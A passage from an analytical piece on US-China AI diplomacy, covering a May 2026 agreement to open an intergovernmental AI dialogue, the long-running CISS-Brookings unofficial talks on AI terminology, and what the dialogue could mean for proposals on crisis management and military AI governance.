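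They were too pessimistic, at least about talks. In May 2026 the Chinese and American leaders met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The Chinese edition describes the dialogue as resuming, which is more accurate given the 2024 meeting.

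Unofficial talks had continued in the meantime. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held fourteen rounds since October 2019, and each side has published three studies of AI terminology. The terminology matters because two governments cannot agree on a red line for autonomous weapons if they mean different things by "autonomous". Lu Chuanying and Qi Haotian both wrote chapters for the CISS volume, Lu on the two countries' routes to artificial general intelligence and Qi on military AI.

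The agreement CISS described in June was only to hold talks, and a hotline or a limit on weapons would require another agreement. The agreement to talk is most relevant to Lu and Cai Yue's proposals for crisis management and Ding and Jiang's for arms governance. It also gives the two sides a chance to discuss the differences in perceived risk that concern Qi. It is much less relevant to self-reliance, which China can pursue without another country's consent.

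The dialogue could matter for Que's advice if officials used it to compare their assessments, which they could do without revealing how their weapons work. They could begin by discussing failures that both sides have already seen in civilian systems, and what each side would do if a similar failure happened in a military system.
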